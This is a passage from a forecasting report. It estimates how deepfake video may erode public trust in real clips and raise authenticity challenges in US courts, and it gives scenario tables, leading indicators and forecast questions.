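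Overconfidence may slow the change further. Xue and colleagues found that participants who were too sure of their individual judgments were more inclined to call clips human-made and more willing to share them. Such people will probably keep accepting most videos for longer than the formula suggests. The finding is a correlation from one survey, so it deserves only a little weight.

### Paths for the public

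Each path below starts from a false alarm rate of 33% in 2026 and a survey figure of 58% in 2025. The probabilities are judgments based on the evidence, and other forecasters could reasonably differ on any of them by ten percentage points or more.

| Path | Quantity | 2028 | 2031 | 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (35%) | Real clips that viewers call fake | 34% | 35% | 38% |
| | People worried about real and fake online news | 59% | 61% | 63% |
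| Middle (45%) | Real clips that viewers call fake | 35% | 39% | 45% |
| | People worried about real and fake online news | 62% | 66% | 71% |
| Fast (20%) | Real clips that viewers call fake | 40% | 51% | 69% |
| | People worried about real and fake online news | 66% | 73% | 82% |

Each outcome is assigned to the closest path. For 2031, a false alarm rate below about 37%, including any decline, counts as slow, and a rate above 45% counts as fast. The probability-weighted average of the three paths for 2031 is 40%.

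The slow path assumes, with good support, that viewers will roughly keep their present habits as fakes improve. In *DF26*, the false alarm rate was almost the same for old and new collections, although the new fakes were much harder to catch. Hashmi and colleagues found that telling people the answers did not make them reject more real clips. Trust in photographs also seems to have survived Photoshop. In log-odds, false alarms on the slow path rise by 0.02 a year, a quarter of the speech trend, and worry rises at a third of its recent rate.

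The middle path continues the recent trend in worry and raises false alarms by 0.05 a year, which allows for the chance that the listening game exaggerated the growth in distrust. It does not require viewers to become more cynical, because false alarms also rise when viewers get worse at telling real clips from fake ones. Someone who assumes that half the clips in a test are fake, and answers as accurately as she can, should reject 39% of the real ones at a sensitivity (d′) of 0.55 and 45% at 0.25. Sensitivity could easily fall that far in ten years, since it is already almost zero for one generator's clips.

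In the fast path, false alarms rise by 0.15 a year, nearly twice the speech trend, and worry grows at double its recent rate. By 2031, people worldwide would be as worried as Americans are now. The most likely cause would be people coming to believe that a larger share of clips are fake, perhaps after a few famous ones turned out to be synthetic. A modest change in belief could be enough, because at a d′ of 0.4, viewers need to think only 57% of clips are fake to produce a false alarm rate of 69%.

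The fast path gets as much as 20% mainly because Americans' concern about AI jumped by 14 points in a single year. A similar jump would also make the path's smooth figures wrong. For example, the false alarm rate might stay at 35% until 2030 and reach 55% a year later.

By 2028 the slow and middle paths will differ by about one point on false alarms, much less than the difference between sets of clips. Only the fast path is likely to be distinguishable by then.

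Worry depends heavily on politics, so it could also rise on the fast path while viewers kept accepting real clips at today's rate. The table pairs the two because highly publicised fakes would affect both, but they are only loosely linked.

### Paths for the courts

The federal survey covered only one two-year period, so there is no trend in challenges to extrapolate. According to Starling Lab, Pfefferkorn thought in June 2026 that deepfakes had yet to truly reach the federal courts. The paths below assume that challenges per judge double every six years (slow), three years (middle) or two years (fast).

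The committee did not approve its draft federal rule in October, so the next chance is spring 2027. Approval in any spring leads to a rule in December two years later, which makes December 2029 the earliest date.

Suppose there is a one-in-eight chance each spring that the committees approve a deepfake rule for public comment, and that four in five approved rules take effect.

- A rule in force by the end of 2031 needs approval by the spring of 2029, which leaves three springs. The chance is 0.8 × (1 − (7/8)³), or about 26%.
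- A rule in force by the end of 2036 needs approval by the spring of 2034, which leaves eight springs. The chance is 0.8 × (1 − (7/8)⁸), or about 53%.
- A rule in force by the end of 2028 would probably need an Act of Congress, and the chance is perhaps 1%.

The estimated chance is only one in eight each spring, even though a draft is already written, because the committee has worked on a deepfake rule for about three years without publishing one and the Department of Justice opposes the draft. Law360 also describes officials as close to shelving the AI rules amid concerns about the burden on litigators and how to define AI. A chance of one in four each spring would raise the figures to 46% and 72%, and one in twenty would lower them to 11% and 27%.

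The table divides those totals among the three paths because a rule is more likely when judges see more challenges. The judges' figures cover the two years ending in the year shown.

| Path | Judges who see a challenge, 2028 | 2031 | 2036 | Rule in force by end of 2031 | By end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (40%) | 2% | 3% | 6% | 15% | 35% |
| Middle (40%) | 3% | 6% | 18% | 25% | 55% |
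| Fast (20%) | 4% | 12% | 52% | 50% | 85% |

The slow path assumes that challenges to video evidence remain expensive and mostly fail. Judges keep requiring some evidence before they look into a claim that a video is fake, as Brown describes Iowa's high court doing, and lawyers learn that such challenges are rarely worth the effort. Trust could also erode slowly if fakes are common but convincing enough that nobody objects.

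The middle path assumes that cheaper forgeries and better-known precedents steadily increase challenges. By 2036, nearly one in five federal judges would see a challenge in a two-year period, so the problem would be familiar but not routine.

In the fast path, by 2036 half of federal judges have seen a challenge to a video's origin in the previous two years. That would probably take a well-publicised miscarriage of justice, or a lasting change in which lawyers question a video's origin as routinely as they question a witness's memory. A low-cost detector that many lawyers trusted could have the same effect, even if it were often wrong.

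The survey's wording limits what these figures can show, because a rise in challenges could come from more fakes, more false claims that real videos are fake, or more careful lawyers. Each would affect trust differently. A judge who saw five challenges and rejected all of them might trust video more as a result.

### Why courts may move later than the public

A recording shown in court usually comes with a witness, a known owner and an opponent who has a reason to challenge it, while one in a social media feed may come with only a username. A judge therefore has much better information about the source, and a general belief that fakes are common has less influence on how she treats any one exhibit. This advantage could disappear for recordings that nobody can trace, and New York's judges have already become more cautious about those.

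Judges can also respond without new rules, which reduces the pressure to write them. Lee (2026), in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, explains that Canada's new guidance applies existing principles such as reliability and cross-examination, and that judges should neither accept a claim of fakery just because the technology exists nor dismiss it without consideration. In *R. v. Medow* (2025), an Ontario court accepted that deepfakes exist and are improving but rejected unsupported claims that somebody had manipulated police body-camera footage. The law firm Baker Botts also advises lawyers to raise AI evidence issues early in a case, including in the wording of protective orders.

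According to the UIC Law Library, the committee has also chosen to hold its draft in reserve in case problems arise. A rule adopted this way would come more than two years after the problems began.

Judges may also be slow to notice that the fakes in their courtrooms are improving. Legal training gave no advantage in the Florida State experiment, so judges depend on litigants to object. A litigant who is fooled, or who can't afford an expert, may never do so.

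The history of photography suggests a similar timeline. If courts again need 15 to 25 years to settle how to treat a new kind of recording, counting from the first face-swapping tools in 2017, they will finish between 2032 and 2042. That is slightly later than the table's estimate, but courts may move faster this time because the committee already has a draft, which nineteenth-century judges lacked.

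Some parts of the legal system could still change early. Jurors are members of the public, so a sudden rise in public doubt would affect verdicts years before it changed the federal rules. A state high court can change the law for its own courts in one decision. Judges in family courts, where homemade fakes are probably most common, could become wary of video well before the federal judges whom researchers have surveyed.

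## Indicators to watch and the main uncertainties

A leading indicator is a measurable quantity that tends to change before trust does. The best one for public trust would be a yearly test in which new volunteers judge the same real clips, but nobody runs one. Most existing figures track federal judges or the supply of fakes. Supply affects trust mainly through people's beliefs about how common fakes are.

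### How common synthetic video is

Nobody has a reliable figure for how much of the video people watch is made by AI. CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026) reports an estimate by Hany Farid, a leading deepfake expert, that half of the content widely viewed on the internet is fake. This is his judgement, and checking it would require a list of the posts and a definition of "fake", which might cover AI cartoons as well as forged confessions. Farid also spends a lot of time on files that somebody already suspects, which may make fakes seem more common to him than they are.

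The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks American political advertising, counts ads that use AI, but only campaign ads. Its staff follow news reports about AI ads, search for ads with an AI disclaimer, and look for signs of AI in the ads they already track. The spending figures are estimates from the tracking company AdImpact. The table combines the Project's first count, from *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, its update in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), and the October count that Greenwood (2026) describes in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*.

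| Count | AI ads found | Spending | Ads with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | About $20 million | 48% |
| Early September 2026 | 164 | Just under $80 million | 31% |
| Up to 11 October 2026 | 220 | Over $137 million | 27% |

*Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) puts the final total at more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. The multiple is so large because the Project found less than $50,000 of such spending in 2024. By May, AI ads made up only about 1% of the nearly $2 billion that campaigns had spent, if the two totals cover the same advertising.

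The Project says its counts are too low, since many ads carry no disclaimer and good AI footage is hard to recognise. The undercount may also be growing, because disclaimers, one of the easier ways to find AI ads, are becoming less useful. Based on the percentages in the table, only about one in seven of the 56 ads added between September and October had one.

Many of these ads are not deepfakes. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes uses ranging from replacing stock footage of a handshake to fabricating a monologue by James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas.

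Sampling an ordinary feed would come closer to what viewers see. In 2025 the video-editing company Kapwing opened a new YouTube account and sorted the first 500 short videos the site recommended. About a fifth were AI-generated. But a new account's feed differs from that of someone with years of viewing history, and Kapwing's staff may have missed the best fakes. Most AI clips in such a feed are also entertainment that deceives nobody.

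At the sensitivity Xue and colleagues measured, a viewer who believes a fifth of clips are fake should reject about 1% of real clips, while a viewer who believes half are fake should reject 37%.

People can also expect harm from AI content before much of it has appeared. In early March 2026, 85% of Americans told Marist University's pollsters that AI-generated political content would spread misinformation about the midterms, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*. Yet only 13 of the 33 AI ads on the Wesleyan Media Project's May list had appeared before April. Some respondents may have been thinking of ordinary posts rather than ads, but the figure was already so high that experience later in the campaign could not raise it much.

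### Ten indicators

The table compares possible readings with the slow, middle and fast paths estimated earlier. The lead times are rough judgements. Five of the ten indicators have no regularly published data.

| What it measures | Latest value | Publisher | Path it would support | Lead time | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal judges who saw a deepfake challenge in two years | 1.6% (2024–25) | Federal Judicial Center | 2028: 2% slow, 3% middle, 4% fast | 1–3 years before a new rule | Judges who have seen one may be likelier to reply |
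| Court decisions that discuss a deepfake challenge | No full count; Capra collected four federal cases from 2026 | Nobody regularly | Fast, if the yearly count doubles every two years | About a year before the judges' survey | Most disputes leave no written decision |
| Vote to publish Rule 901(c) | No approval as of October 2026 | Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules | Middle or fast, if it comes by spring 2028 | About 2½ years before the rule takes effect | The committee could publish it as a precaution |
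| Real clips called fake in a repeated video test | About 33%, the average of five one-off tests (2025–26) | Nobody yet | 2028: 34% slow, 35% middle, 40% fast | Several years before a new rule | Volunteers expect half the clips to be fake |
| Share of online video that people think is fake, from a yearly question with fixed wording | No baseline | Nobody yet | Fast, if the typical answer passes 50% | Perhaps a year before viewers reject more clips | People are poor at estimating percentages |
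| Worry about what is real and fake in online news | 58% (2025) | Reuters Institute | 2028: 59% slow, 62% middle, 66% fast | Unclear | It rises and falls with politics |
| Suspected fakes that turn out to be genuine | About a third (2026) | WITNESS | Fast, if it rises towards a half | Up to a year before surveys | It depends on which files people submit |
| New phones that sign video by default | No published share | Nobody yet | Slow, if most new phones do so by 2029 | 3–5 years, because people keep old phones | Messaging apps remove the signatures |
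| Price of a forensic examination | No regular price series | Nobody yet | Middle or fast for courts, if it falls sharply | 1–2 years before challenges increase | A cheap examination may be a bad one |
| Spending on AI-made political ads | Over $137 million by 11 October 2026 | Wesleyan Media Project | Fast, if faked speeches become common in 2028 | Up to a year before surveys | Most of the ads need not deceive anybody |

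The judges' survey would be quick to repeat. Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Panel Debates AI, Deepfakes as Shutdown Continues* describes Judge Jesse Furman raising the idea of the first survey at the evidence committee's November 2025 meeting, and the Federal Judicial Center released the results on 25 March 2026. With the same number of replies, a result of 4% would be clearly above the first survey's 1.6%, but 3% would be only just outside what chance could explain. One repeat could therefore tell the slow path from the fast one, but not reliably tell either from the middle path. The repeat should also ask how each challenge ended, since rejected challenges need not reduce trust.

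Court decisions can be counted without relying on judges to answer a questionnaire. A Texas Law Review essay, *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, analysed federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 that dealt with one way of authenticating evidence, showing that a process or system gives accurate results. Researchers could run a similar search for "deepfake" every year, but they would have to read each decision, because a simple word count would include challenges that never happened. New York's ruling on the abuse videos, for example, discusses deepfakes although nobody had mentioned them in the family court.

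The price of a forensic examination matters most in court, while the delay matters more on social media. In a New York Times profile reposted by the UCLA Faculty Association (2026), Farid was still confident that he could solve almost any case, given time. But an average post has a half-life of under 90 seconds, and Farid said that "within 20 minutes, the whole ballgame's basically over". An examination that cost $50 and took a day would therefore help litigants a great deal but hardly help viewers. Both sides in court could afford it, including the owner of a genuine clip, so more challenges would not necessarily mean less trust.

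Pollsters could start asking the survey question next year at little cost, perhaps worded as "Of every 100 videos you saw online last week, how many do you think AI made to look real?" If the wording changed later, earlier and later results couldn't be compared. For example, Americans' reported confidence jumped from 47% to 71% between differently worded polls.

### The main uncertainties, largest first

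The biggest uncertainty is whether people who doubt video doubt all of it or only clips from sources they don't know. Most of the tests behind the forecast show clips without a source, so they can't separate the two. Even weak trust in a source could make a large difference. The viewer who believes half of all clips are fake should reject about 37% of real clips when she knows nothing about their source, but only about 2% from an account she thinks is three times as likely to show any given real clip as any given fake one. If most people reason this way, news organisations could keep most of their credibility even on the fast path, while bystanders lost most of theirs. Researchers could test this by showing the same real clip to random groups under a broadcaster's name, a stranger's name and no name.

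Doubt in the laboratory may also be a poor guide to doubt at home. Farid told WGBH that participants in his studies hear beforehand that half the items are real and half are AI-generated. This is a sensible way to measure how well people see the difference, but participants also learn how suspicious to be. People scrolling through a feed get no such instructions, so the laboratory rate could rise from 33% to 40% by 2031 with almost no change in how many real clips they reject at home, or the rate at home could rise while the laboratory rate stayed the same.

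A single shock could change the forecast faster than anything else, and the most likely one is a wrongful conviction based on fake footage. The Texas indictment based on fabricated evidence came close, but it drew little attention and, as Brinsa points out, nobody has established that generative AI made the evidence. A conviction overturned because the main exhibit was AI-generated would be much harder to ignore.

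If that happened before the spring of 2028 and raised the chance of the committees approving a rule each spring from one in eight to one in two, the chance of a deepfake rule being in force by the end of 2031 would rise from 26% to about 63%. If the public moved lastingly from the middle path to the fast one, the false alarm rate in 2031 would be 12 percentage points higher. But the doubt might not last, since the effects of a single warning probably fade within weeks.

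Differences between countries affect the starting level more than the trend. In 2025, worry about telling real news from fake was 27 points higher in the United States than in Western Europe. The slow and fast paths for worldwide worry are 12 points apart in 2031, so a worldwide forecast is a poor guide to any one country. Courts differ as well. Mach reports that lawyers in Canada expect more deepfake evidence and more claims that genuine evidence is fake. But the Canadian Judicial Council's guidance creates no new law, as Lee explains, so a count of new rules would miss any change in how Canadian judges treat video.

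Signed capture will probably matter least before 2031. If every phone sold from the start of 2028 signed video by default, and people replaced a quarter of all phones each year, about 68% of phones would sign video by the end of 2031. The real share will almost certainly be lower. California's law requires phones to embed a record of origin by default, but it covers only models first produced for sale in the state from 2028, and most countries have no such law. Signing could matter much more by 2036, and could raise or lower trust, since it would make signed clips easier to trust and honest unsigned ones easier to dismiss.

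### Three forecast questions

A forecast question needs a date, a source and a rule for settling it. Nobody has run the repeated video test, so it can't yet be the basis for such a question, but three other indicators can.

1. **Will the US federal judiciary publish a deepfake rule for public comment by 30 September 2027?** The source is the judiciary's own list of proposed amendments. The answer is yes if the list includes an evidence rule that makes the side offering a suspected fake prove that it is more likely than not authentic. The assumption of a one-in-eight chance each spring gives about 12%. Forecasters could get an early hint from the committee's spring report, the successor to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026). A yes would still leave adoption uncertain. Proposed Rule 707, on the reliability of AI output, drew more than 70 written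 comments after its publication in 2025, and Baker Botts notes that the committee's options in May 2026 were revision, another round of comment or further study.

2. **Will at least 3% of federal judges who answer a repeat survey report a deepfake challenge in 2027 or 2028?** The source is a Federal Judicial Center report published by 31 December 2029. The question is void if the Center publishes no repeat by then, changes the wording or receives fewer than 500 replies. A result of 3% or more would be very unlikely on the slow path, about an even bet on the middle path and very likely on the fast one. Weighting the paths by their probabilities gives about 40%.

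3. **Will at least 62% of respondents worry about what is real and fake in online news in the Reuters Institute's 2028 survey?** The source is the Institute's 2028 Digital News Report, and the rule uses its published figure for all markets. The question is void if the Institute drops the item, rewords it or has not published the figure by 31 December 2028. The chance is about 45%. A yes would fit the middle path or the fast one, but it would be weaker evidence about video than a yes to a question about recordings, which no pollster yet asks every year.
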